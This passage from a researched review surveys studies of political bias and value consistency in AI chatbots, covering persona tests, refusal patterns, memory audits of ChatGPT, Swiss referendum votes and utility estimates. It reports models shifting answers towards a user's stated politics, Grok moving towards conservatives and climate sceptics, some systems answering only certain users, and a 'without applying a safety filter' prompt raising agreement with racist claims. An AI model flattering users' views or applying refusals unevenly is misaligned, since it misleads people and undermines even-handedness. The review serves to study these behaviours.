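The most informative test presented the person asking as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" instead of a researcher. If the models leaned left to please an academic, the retiree should have got noticeably more conservative answers. On average, the distance from Democrats rose by only about 0.03 for the retiree and the ordinary American, and it did not rise for the student. It rose by 0.47 for the conservative Republican. GPT-5 was a partial exception, with a rise of 0.14 for the ordinary American.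 The models may have assumed that these people lean left too, but a real lean in the models is a simpler explanation.

There is therefore much better evidence that models change their answers substantially when a user says they are conservative than that models assume an auditor is asking. This effect also limits what a standard bias test can predict, since a model that scores well left of center may give mostly Republican answers to a conservative user.

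### Which users get an answer

Forced-choice questions can't show whether an assistant answers some users and refuses others. Timoneda tested for this in the study published in September 2026 by counting refusals as a separate result. In each conversation, a scripted user spent seven messages making small talk and revealing a view on the topic. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and political identity. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza.

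Timoneda distinguishes five types of policy on whom to answer and what to say. An engager answers most users and moves towards their views, while a fixed-position system gives most users the same answer. An abstainer declines to answer nearly everyone. A selective abstainer also declines in general but answers some kinds of user. A conditional engager seldom answers, but moves towards the user's views when it does.

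On abortion, the six systems fell into four of these types. The table gives the lowest and highest average stance across user groups, on the scale where 10 means abortion should be legal in all cases. It leaves out refusals.

| System | Answers refused | Lowest and highest average | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 | Engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | – | Selective abstainer |
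| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 | Conditional engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 | Conditional engager |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No answers | Abstainer |

GPT told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its average answer to strongly conservative users was a compromise. When Grok answered, it gave liberals a position near the middle and strong conservatives one close to a total ban. Claude was unusually willing to answer strong conservatives, but it did not consistently agree with them, since some of its answers favoured legal abortion and others opposed it.

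The evidence is stronger on which users each system answered than on how its stance changed from user to user. Claude took a position in only 65 scored answers and Grok in 122, and the users who got answers may have differed from those who did not. Timoneda's statistical check for such differences confirmed that stance followed the user for every system that answered on abortion except Claude. GPT's result is the most reliable because it answered almost everyone.

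A model can also express an opinion before it refuses to give one. DeepSeek and Mistral declined about three quarters of the direct questions, but they had already reacted to the user's earlier remarks. By the last of those remarks, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. An audit that scored only the reply to the final question would miss these differences.

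### From pizza to Nazism

Pineapple on pizza served as a control, because agreeing with users about it carries no risk for a developer. All six systems followed the user's taste. Even Claude, which was reserved on abortion, averaged 4.5 with users who disliked the topping and 8.2 with those who liked it, so its restraint on abortion doesn't come from an inability to adapt. Timoneda calls that restraint a choice by the developer, but behaviour alone can't establish this. A model could also learn to decline political questions from example answers that nobody chose for that purpose, as the models trained on WildChat did.

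On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and believers almost identical answers in line with the scientific consensus. Gemma did the same when it took a position, but it did so in only a little over half of its replies to sceptics. On a scale where 10 represents the consensus, Grok's average fell from 9.64 when it knew nothing about the user to 6.78 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. All six systems condemned Nazism, whether the user was sympathetic to it or neutral.

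A system's type can change from one contested topic to another. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek became an engager and Claude refused 96 per cent of the time, with no exception for any group. Timoneda also had users in the abortion conversations ask about gun access, which they had not mentioned before. Only Grok's answers about guns followed the user's views on abortion, although all the systems could place users on a general scale from conservative to liberal.

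### Two releases of Grok

A new release can change which users a system accommodates. Timoneda ran the abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 seldom answered until the user had pressed twice, and then it moved towards the user's view on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 answered sooner. It took positions between 3.9 and 4.7 with strong liberals, but it still moved towards conservatives, averaging 3.58 with moderate ones and 0.83 with strong ones. A single AI judge scored these answers, so the figures differ slightly from those in the table.

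Scoring refusals as 5 gives the two releases averages of 5.10 and 4.72, which looks like almost no change. The shift fits Musk's public statements, but Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended it. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

### What memory does in real accounts

These experiments all used invented users, but the pre-election audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton used real ChatGPT accounts from five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent questions about the candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

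Without the repetition, the researchers would have mistaken some run-to-run variation for personalisation. Two answers from the same setting show how much variation to expect when memory isn't involved:

effect of memory = average difference between settings − average difference within a setting

Answers to questions about local election news were scored from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans). Answers with and without memory differed by at least one point 38 per cent of the time. Two answers from the same setting differed that much 24 per cent of the time, so memory accounts for only the remaining 14 percentage points.

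Across all questions, the effect of personalisation was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the scale. Two AI judges from different companies scored the answers without knowing which ones had used memory. Personalisation increased the usual difference between two answers by about a fifth, so most of the variation a user would notice is still due to chance.

There is stronger evidence that answers shift than for which way they shift. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. They were at least a point closer to that party in 19 per cent of cases and at least a point further away in 14 per cent. The shift for Republicans alone was not statistically clear. For Democrats, the judges' scores were consistent with a simpler measure, as memory also reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56 to 48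 per cent. Neither ChatGPT's tone towards the candidates nor the political lean of the websites it cited changed, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised.

Between 11 and 14 November, after the election, the team repeated the test with 167 people from the same states. According to results on the CITP Blog, run by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, memory's effect on slant was 0.16 standard deviations. The shift towards the user's party was 0.08, which could be due to chance. In both audits, memory had a small effect on slant, and there was only modest evidence that it favoured the user's side.

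### Voting advice after the vote

The clearest change between the two audits was in how often ChatGPT recommended a candidate. It almost never did so before the election, but afterwards, when people asked whom they should have voted for, it named one candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers. One answer about corporate corruption in Texas called the Democrat James Talarico the closest match to the user's priorities, then gave a table of his positions alone. Most of the 34 answers favoured Democrats. The change was unrelated to memory, since 17 of the answers came with memory on and 17 with it off.

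The sources changed too. Before the vote, 78 per cent of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information and supplies it to ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. OpenAI may have relaxed its safeguards when the election ended, or the safeguards may apply only to questions about a future vote. It's impossible to tell which from the audit, because the researchers had also put the questions into the past tense. Even after the vote, more than nine in ten answers didn't name a candidate.

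### Why declared politics has a larger effect

Answers differed much more in the laboratory than on real accounts. With memory on, ChatGPT's answers to Democrats and Republicans moved apart by 0.19 standard deviations, or about a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale. In the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, labels produced gaps of 0.61 to 1.48 points on a shorter scale. The scales measure slightly different things, but that can't explain a difference this large.

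The main reason is probably that a stated identity is a stronger signal than an account's history. "As a conservative Republican" comes directly before the question and states the user's politics. An account's history mixes any political remarks with recipes, job applications and homework, and may contain no politics at all. When participants in the first audit asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them, it mentioned past conversations about politics, elections or government for 41 per cent. For the others, it may have had only details such as age or occupation, and the biography experiment suggests that those have little effect on models' answers. An assistant can also fail to save what a user says, as happened with the eleven messages about gun rights.

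Real users are also less extreme than the scripted ones. The largest laboratory effects come from comparing a committed conservative with a committed progressive. The man in West Virginia who votes Republican but leans left on immigration would shift the answers in both directions, even if ChatGPT remembered everything he had said.

The questions also differed. Törnberg and Schimmel chose the survey items that divide the parties most and allowed only single-letter answers, so a slight change in the model's preference can switch the result from one side to the other. The Princeton team asked mostly about candidates' positions and recent events, and ChatGPT's answers before the election averaged 731 words. Facts limit how much such answers can change, and a shift of emphasis in one paragraph hardly affects the overall score. OpenAI had also added election safeguards to ChatGPT, while Törnberg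 and Schimmel used an API with no system prompt.

The audits may miss some personalisation too. Even with memory off, the model can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. If these affect the slant, they do so whether memory is on or off, so subtracting one result from the other removes their effect. An average across all participants can also hide a larger effect on people who often discuss politics with ChatGPT.

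No study has yet varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would ask the same questions from the same accounts, but add a sentence stating the user's politics to half of the questions. If the answers then shifted as much as they did in the laboratory, the main explanation would be that people's histories reveal little about their politics. If they still barely shifted, ChatGPT's safeguards or the type of question would matter more. Histories may reveal more as people keep their accounts for longer. In the second audit, ChatGPT mentioned political conversations for 50 per cent of participants, though not all of them had taken part in the first audit and there had just been an election.

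## How answers change with wording, task and language

Even when the same person is asking, an assistant's answers can change with the wording of the question, the task around it, the language and the answers that the format allows. Much of the evidence comes from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four options, ranging from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website converts their answers into a position on two axes, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models, ten of which had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options.

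### What a forced choice adds

Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models of the time, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 2, without telling them to choose an option. Three of the four GPT models never picked one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for only about three quarters of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six refused to answer.

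A forced choice can make a slight tendency in a small share of a model's replies look like a firm view. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's replies about assisted dying survey the arguments, 6 per cent answer yes and 4 per cent answer no. A format that accepts only yes or no excludes the surveys, so yes makes up 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 60 per cent of the remaining replies. At a temperature of zero, where the model always gives the most likely answer, it would answer yes every time.

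The pressure to choose can also change the result. Some prompts added that if the model did not choose, the user would lose their job or their grandmother would die. One Mistral model complied with every version, the Llama 2 models stopped choosing when the prompt mentioned such consequences, and the GPT-4 models rarely complied.

Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten ways of introducing the question, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did on 14. Both models were always in the left-libertarian quarter of the map, but their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same map.

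The researchers then asked for a blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast contribution about each proposition. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its own text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had encouraged agreement. But the writing prompts told the models to take a clear stance, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have taken a side without that instruction.

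Reversing a question can reveal a habit of agreeing. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of asking whether men and women should have the same rights, then whether men should have more rights than women. A model that answers yes both times is following the wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected free text as well as ratings partly to guard against this habit.

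### Questions that presume an answer

Even in free text, a model's stated opinion can change with the wording of a question that presumes an answer. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains about 115,000 pairs of opposed prompts based on Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers overall, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development. An AI judge scores each pair of replies from 0 (complete contradiction) to 100 (complete consistency). A pair scores 100 if the model refuses both prompts and 50 if it refuses only one.

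Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 68 and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 66, while GPT-5 averaged 26 and its chat version 19. A base model scored 7. Refusals explain little of Claude Sonnet 4's score, since it refused both prompts in 2 per cent of pairs and one prompt in 9 per cent. It said more often that it lacked information, in 24 per cent of its answers.

Gupta and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of coherent values. But a user who asks for the case for sweatshops may just want to read it, and both companies' written rules allow an assistant to argue for a position on request. Anthropic's test of even-handedness rewards a model for arguing both sides equally well. A model can read the words "you believe" in the request as an assignment or as a question about its views. A loaded question is therefore a poor way to find out what GPT-5 would say unprompted.

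### The compass test in 14 languages

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, repeated the compass test with eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, option order and other details for each model and setting. In the main experiment, they read the probabilities that each model gave to the four option labels instead of having it write an answer. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, much as in the calculation about assisted dying. Their results therefore don't show how often the models would take a side in conversation.

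Before testing the models, the researchers worked out the website's hidden scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers. On axes from −10 to 10, a respondent who always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 towards authoritarianism, so a formatting habit can look like an ideology. Reversing the options in some runs and averaging the results moves that respondent's score back to the centre.

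A score near the centre can reflect moderate answers or random ones. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, but only half of its answers pointed in the left or libertarian direction, the share expected from random choices. For Gemma 3 27B the share was about 70 per cent, so the larger model's lean showed in its individual answers too. When the researchers told the 27B model to answer as a centrist, it chose far fewer "strongly" options, but its answers mostly kept the same direction.

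One instruction told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a version of the test where the models wrote a reply before choosing, this raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale, and agreement with astrology by 1.20 steps. Debevc and colleagues call these results exploratory, but agreement with both statements suggests that the models were going along with the prompt.

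Qwen's reasoning mode, which writes before answering, gave economic scores 0.33 points further left than its ordinary chat mode, and its results varied less between prompts. Röttger and colleagues had found a shift in the opposite direction with older models, whose written answers were generally further right on economics than their multiple-choice answers. *GYROval* (2026) describes a similar dispute over cultural values. In one study it cites, models' choices were close to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural effects grew stronger once the models could answer freely. There is therefore no standard way to predict a model's free answers from its forced-choice score.

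### Forty-eight Swiss referendums

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared a questionnaire with decisions voters had actually faced. Switzerland suits this comparison because its citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year, and the government explains each one in a booklet.

Barmettler first gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. He scored 67 of the questions and compared the answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament. An answer counts as 0 for no, 25 for rather no, 75 for rather yes and 100 for yes. The match with a party is:

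agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − member's answer)² ÷ 100²)

If a model's answer is "yes" and a member's is "rather yes", the difference is 25 and the agreement on that question is about 94. If one answer is "yes" and the other is "no", the agreement is 0.

He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026, mainly using the short summary in each booklet. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of the time in German, so the comparison excludes it. He measured agreement with a party as the share of a model's votes that matched the party's official recommendation.

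In the questionnaire, the eight remaining models mostly agreed more with parties further to the left. The rank correlation between a party's left-to-right position and its agreement with a model averaged −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right. In the referendums, the correlation rose for all eight models, to an average of 0.34, and most models agreed most with a centre party, Die Mitte. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte in the questionnaire, but 22 points less in the referendums.

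| Model | "Yes" votes in German | Lowest and highest "yes" share by language | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 46% and 48% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% and 50% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 45% and 52% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 6% and 17% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 54% and 60% | 81% |
| Command A (Cohere) | 50% | 40% and 54% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% and 94% | 58% |
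| Mistral Large | 17% | 17% and 82% | 50% |

Barmettler's preferred explanation is caution about change. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree less with those parties, even if it hasn't moved to the right. Grok's answers fit this explanation well. In German it approved only three of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91 per cent of those where yes was the progressive answer and 94 per cent of those where yes was the conservative answer. Mistral also mostly voted no. But the other six models approved between 45 and 65 per cent of the proposals, and their agreement moved towards the centre too, so caution can't easily explain the whole shift.

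Memorised results may partly explain the models' answers. GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, and its training data probably included news reports of many results. Barmettler argues that memorising the results wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with. But if the centre parties are usually on the winning side, a model that repeats the results will agree with them most. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but the two models whose figures he reports had only eight such votes each.

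The contrast between principles and practice is also less clear-cut than the title suggests. Smartvote asks about specific policies, such as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler's prompts included arguments on both sides, while the short referendum summaries did not. The topics, the answer scale and the measure of each party's position also differed. Asking about the same 48 proposals in both formats would reveal how much the format matters. The study does show that a left-leaning questionnaire score can be a poor guide to how a model will vote on a given set of proposals.

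### When the language changes the vote

The referendums also allowed a comparison between languages, because the government publishes its booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on all but one proposal. Mistral did so on only half of the proposals, and its share of yes votes rose from 17 per cent in German to 82 per cent in Romansh. The Romansh figure is unreliable because Mistral refused 42 per cent of the questions in that language. Counting the refusals as no would lower it to about 48 per cent.

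These changes don't seem to come from imitating local voters. German-speaking and French-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the proposals they disagreed on were not clearly the ones where the models' German and French answers differed. The sample was too small to rule out a modest link. Llama approved 94 per cent of the proposals in Italian, so it must have backed nearly all of both the progressive and the conservative ones. A tendency to say yes in Italian explains that better than a different political outlook.

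Language and context also affected whether a model answered. Gemini's refusal rate was 98 per cent with the short German text, 13 per cent with the full text and 54 per cent in Romansh. Grok, by contrast, refused more often when the text was longer. Barmettler cites research on Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, which refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19 per cent in English.

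Other studies have found smaller language effects. In the compass test by Debevc and colleagues, changing the language often moved a model's position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on 20-point axes, and rarer languages did not have consistently larger effects. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes a test of 8,000 questions, some translated into Chinese, German and Japanese. The largest models of the time were fairly consistent overall, but less so on controversial subjects such as euthanasia.

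Much of the apparent conflict arises because a compass position is an average over dozens of answers. A model can reverse several answers, some to the left and some to the right, and keep almost the same position. When someone asks Mistral about one referendum in two languages, a reversed answer isn't averaged out. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-5.4 and Claude hardly changed their votes.

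### The claim that models have value systems

If wording and language can reverse an answer, it may seem odd to credit a model with a system of values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models do have one. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which they would prefer, A or B. They asked in both orders and fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ:

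P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each half of the time. If x's average utility is higher by 1 and the square root also equals 1, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. When one set of utilities correctly predicts choices the researchers held back from the fitting, a single ranking accounts for the model's preferences.

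By this measure, larger models were more coherent. An incoherent model might prefer a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

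Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between outcomes. GPT-4o's choices implied a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life, though its answers to direct questions may contradict this.

### The same choice inside another task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) kept this choice between A and B but placed it inside a task. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog (vlog) script, or had no task. It could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, made more than 1.2 million choices.

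In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were closer to fact, such as life expectancy. Each model answered each question in five different tasks, which gave 300 comparisons between pairs of tasks. A model's preferences differed significantly between tasks in 37 per cent of these comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The researchers also reworded the question and changed the temperature for Llama 3.3 70B. Rewording produced significant differences in 10 per cent of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5 per cent.

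With so many choices, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters too. Trhlik and colleagues compared the average rank of richer countries, which they call the Global North, with that of the Global South. The gap changed by an average of 1.9 places out of 15 on matters of taste, but by only 0.4 on the more factual questions. All five models were more favourable to the South than usual when writing a vlog and more favourable to the North when they had no task, so the bare question used in earlier research is not a neutral baseline.

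A second experiment used 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. Rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, but 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The researchers calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five tasks, with "no change" fixed at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. With that spread, an outcome worth twice as much as another in a news article might be worth about five times as much in a Reddit post.

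Some of the changes affected rankings that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three settings.

### What survives of each claim

The two studies broadly agree that models prefer saving lives to receiving money, and money to debt, whatever they are writing. The evidence for coherence also still holds, since a model can rank outcomes consistently within each task but rank some of them differently in another. These differences contradict the idea that a model applies a single set of relative values in every task.

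Precise exchange rates are especially fragile because of how Mazeika and colleagues calculated them. They assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

Solving for N shows that a shift of d in utility multiplies the exchange rate by e^(d/a). If a is 0.5, a shift of 0.5 makes the rate 2.7 times as large. The later study used a simpler formula for its ratios and did not include GPT-4o, so we can't tell from these results what the trade of ten lives for one would become in a news article.

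The factor of 2.47 has two weaknesses. The largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even when they differ only by chance, and a ratio can change greatly when its denominator is close to zero. Using a gain of a million dollars as the fixed comparison avoids the second problem, but the value of a human life still varied by a factor of 1.84.

Mazeika and colleagues could also reply that a model drafting a Reddit post predicts what a Reddit user would prefer, while its own preferences stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out. But Mazeika and colleagues would still need a reason to treat the answer to a bare question as the model's own, because the models also reasoned in a recognisable style when answering bare questions, formal and full of hedges. The choices a model makes while writing are the ones that matter to a person who uses it to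 write.

In this small group of models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama 3.1 8B the least, so greater capability didn't bring more stability.

### What models profess and what they choose

The values a model claims to hold can also differ from those its advice expresses. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (January 2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues gave ten American and Chinese models 40 short portraits of people and asked each model how closely it resembled each person. They then presented the models with 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and offered four possible actions at a time, each expressing a different value. In one case, a parent was upset that an ex-partner planned to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without discussing it first. The options included insisting on being consulted in future and focusing on the child's enjoyment of the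 day.

The researchers counted how often each model chose each of ten values, such as security or achievement. The profiles were almost identical across models, with pairwise correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. But a model's questionnaire profile predicted its choices only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.32. For the 47 people who took both tests, it was 0.41. Each correlation compares only ten values, so the difference between models and people means little.

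The near-perfect agreement is between overall profiles, not individual answers. Two models could each choose security 12 per cent of the time, but in response to different requests. The human participants' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. This suggests the options themselves shaped much of the result, for instance because the action written to express "power" often sounded unattractive to everyone.

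Individual people differed much more than models did, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98. But each person answered about 107 scenarios, while most models answered 15,000 questions in five different wordings, so chance affected the human profiles far more. The study is good evidence that models have similar average priorities when they give advice, but weaker evidence that they would give a particular person the same advice.

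The weak match between the questionnaire scores and the scenario choices has more than one possible cause. Rewording the instructions changed the questionnaire scores by about 9 per cent on average and the scenario choices by 2.5 per cent, so part of the mismatch may come from an unreliable questionnaire. The scenarios also measure what a model would advise someone else to do, which is not quite the same as acting on a value.

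### When "it depends" is an allowed answer

The gap between a model's stated values and its choices in dilemmas depends heavily on whether the model may stay neutral. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The models chose between pairs of values in the abstract, which gave a ranking of their stated values. They also chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, which gave a ranking of what the researchers call revealed values. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings.

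When Llama 3.1 405B had to make a choice in both parts, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract part. When neutral answers were available in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

Both changes happen because the rankings count only decisive answers. In the abstract part, a neutral option removes choices that the model would otherwise make by a narrow margin, like the yes in the assisted dying example. The remaining preferences are stronger and better predict the model's choices in the dilemmas. But when the dilemmas also have a neutral option, some models choose it nearly every time, so the second ranking is based on only a few choices. A correlation near zero is then weak evidence about whether the model follows its stated values.

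Depending on the answer format, a researcher could therefore report that the same Llama model mostly ignores its stated values or that it follows them fairly well. The format also affects comparisons between models. When only the abstract part allowed neutral answers, more capable models followed their stated values more closely, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. When both parts forced a choice, capability had no clear relationship with how closely models followed their stated values. Huang and colleagues' figure of 0.32 also comes from a test that forced a choice in every scenario, and nobody has repeated that test with "it depends" as an option.

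Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap between models' stated values and their choices by putting each model's own ranking of values in the system prompt before the dilemmas. A few small models then followed their rankings slightly better, but many models did worse, including all the Claude models.

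## What a user can infer from a few conversations

A few chats can support the conclusion that two assistants differ on assisted dying, if the user repeats the question. The user might also conclude that one assistant generally leans left, that its developer wanted it to, and that it would act on that leaning when choosing a charity or drafting a letter. These three conclusions need different kinds of evidence, and chatting can supply only some of it.

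### Whether two assistants differ

Suppose one assistant says that the law should allow assisted dying and another only surveys the arguments. Each might have replied differently on another try, and two products can also run on the same model. The difference is therefore informative only if two models disagree with each other more often than one model disagrees with itself. In the worldview survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, two answers from one model differed 13 per cent of the time and answers from two models differed 22 per cent:

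strength of evidence = 0.22 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 1.7

One differing answer favours "different models" over "the same model asked twice" by only 1.7 to 1. A user who started out undecided would now be about 63 per cent sure. A matching answer is weak evidence the other way, with a ratio of 0.78 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.9. If two assistants differed on nine of the survey's 42 questions, which is the average for two models, the combined ratio would be:

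(0.22 ÷ 0.13)⁹ × (0.78 ÷ 0.87)³³ ≈ 3

That is still modest after 42 questions. The calculation treats the questions as independent and equally revealing, but the models disagreed mostly on a few subjects, such as collectivism. A well-chosen question can therefore distinguish two models better than an average one. Some models also answer much more consistently than others, so an unexpected answer is more informative when it comes from Claude Opus 5 than from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

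The figures also depend on what the user asks. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 rarely changed their verdict when given the same moral scenario again, while pairs of different models agreed on only 63 to 77 per cent of verdicts. If a model changed its verdict 3 per cent of the time (an invented figure) and differed from another model 29 per cent of the time, a differing verdict would be nearly 10 times as likely from a different model as from the same one. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and Mistral models score the actions of American presidents twice a day for 30 days. Two different models gave scores of opposite sign in 4.3 per cent of cases. Claude models reversed their own verdict within a day in less than 1 per cent of cases, but Gemini did so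 in almost 4 per cent. A user has to ask an assistant the same question again to learn how consistent its answers are.

Five repetitions may seem plenty. Suppose a user asks each assistant in five new chats whether the law should allow assisted dying, and one says yes four times while the other says yes twice. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large between two assistants that behave identically. There are ten answers, six of them yes, and 210 equally likely ways to distribute the six yeses over the ten chats. One assistant gets one, two, four or five of them in 5, 50, 50 and 5 of those ways:

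p = (5 + 50 + 50 + 5) ÷ 210 ≈ 0.52

If one assistant says yes in four of five chats and another in two of five, chance would produce a gap this large about half the time (p = 0.52). The assistants may still differ, but ten chats are too few to tell. Five chats each can reveal only an extreme difference, such as five yeses against one (p of about 0.05) or five against none (p = 0.008). With 20 chats each and the original proportions, 16 yeses against eight, p falls to about 0.02.

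A fair comparison also requires both assistants to be in the same mode. Many can either answer at once or reason first, and *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that switching between the two changed the verdict of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in 9 of 100 moral scenarios. The result also depends on the question. When answering at once, all five models in the study gave the same verdict on 79 of the scenarios, so a user who asked about one of those would have found no difference in their verdicts.

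### Whether an assistant has a general leaning

A user who has established how an assistant answers questions about assisted dying still knows little about its views on taxes or immigration. To estimate its general leaning, the user has to average its answers to many different questions rather than repeat one.

Suppose someone scores each answer from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model's typical scores differ from question to question with a variance of 0.16, and its answers to any one question differ from run to run with a variance of 0.04. Both numbers are invented. The standard error, which is roughly how far the user's average is likely to fall from the model's true average, is:

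standard error = √(0.16 ÷ questions + 0.04 ÷ (questions × runs))

| Plan | Chats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question, 20 times | 20 | 0.40 |
| 5 questions, 4 times each | 20 | 0.18 |
| 20 questions, once each | 20 | 0.10 |
| 20 questions, 5 times each | 100 | 0.09 |

When the standard error is 0.40, a model with no overall leaning could easily score −0.5 because the user happened to pick an issue on which it leans left. Asking 20 different questions once each, instead of one question 20 times, cuts the error to a quarter. Asking each of the 20 questions five times takes 80 more chats and hardly improves the estimate.

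Real data can behave in the same way. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how often models name particular brands in their recommendations, using a measure of reliability that runs from 0 to 1. Across 250 different questions, one or two runs of each were enough to reach 0.80. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs reached only 0.27, because the versions differed so little that chance variation swamped them. Żatuchin's rule for reaching 0.80 is:

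runs per question = 4 × variance between runs ÷ variance between questions

With the invented variances above, the rule gives exactly one run. It comes from work on brands rather than politics by Żatuchin, whose company sells such audits. Żatuchin also withdrew fixed recommendations from an earlier version after finding that they rested on synthetic data. But the rule is ordinary statistics, and a user can apply it after a small trial.

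All of this assumes that the questions fairly represent the subject. Twenty questions about abortion only measure views on abortion, and if twenty statements all put the left-wing position first, the answers may reflect a habit of agreeing. Reversing half of the statements cancels out the effect of that habit, much as Debevc and colleagues rearranged the answer options on the political compass.

### How the reader's politics affects the judgement

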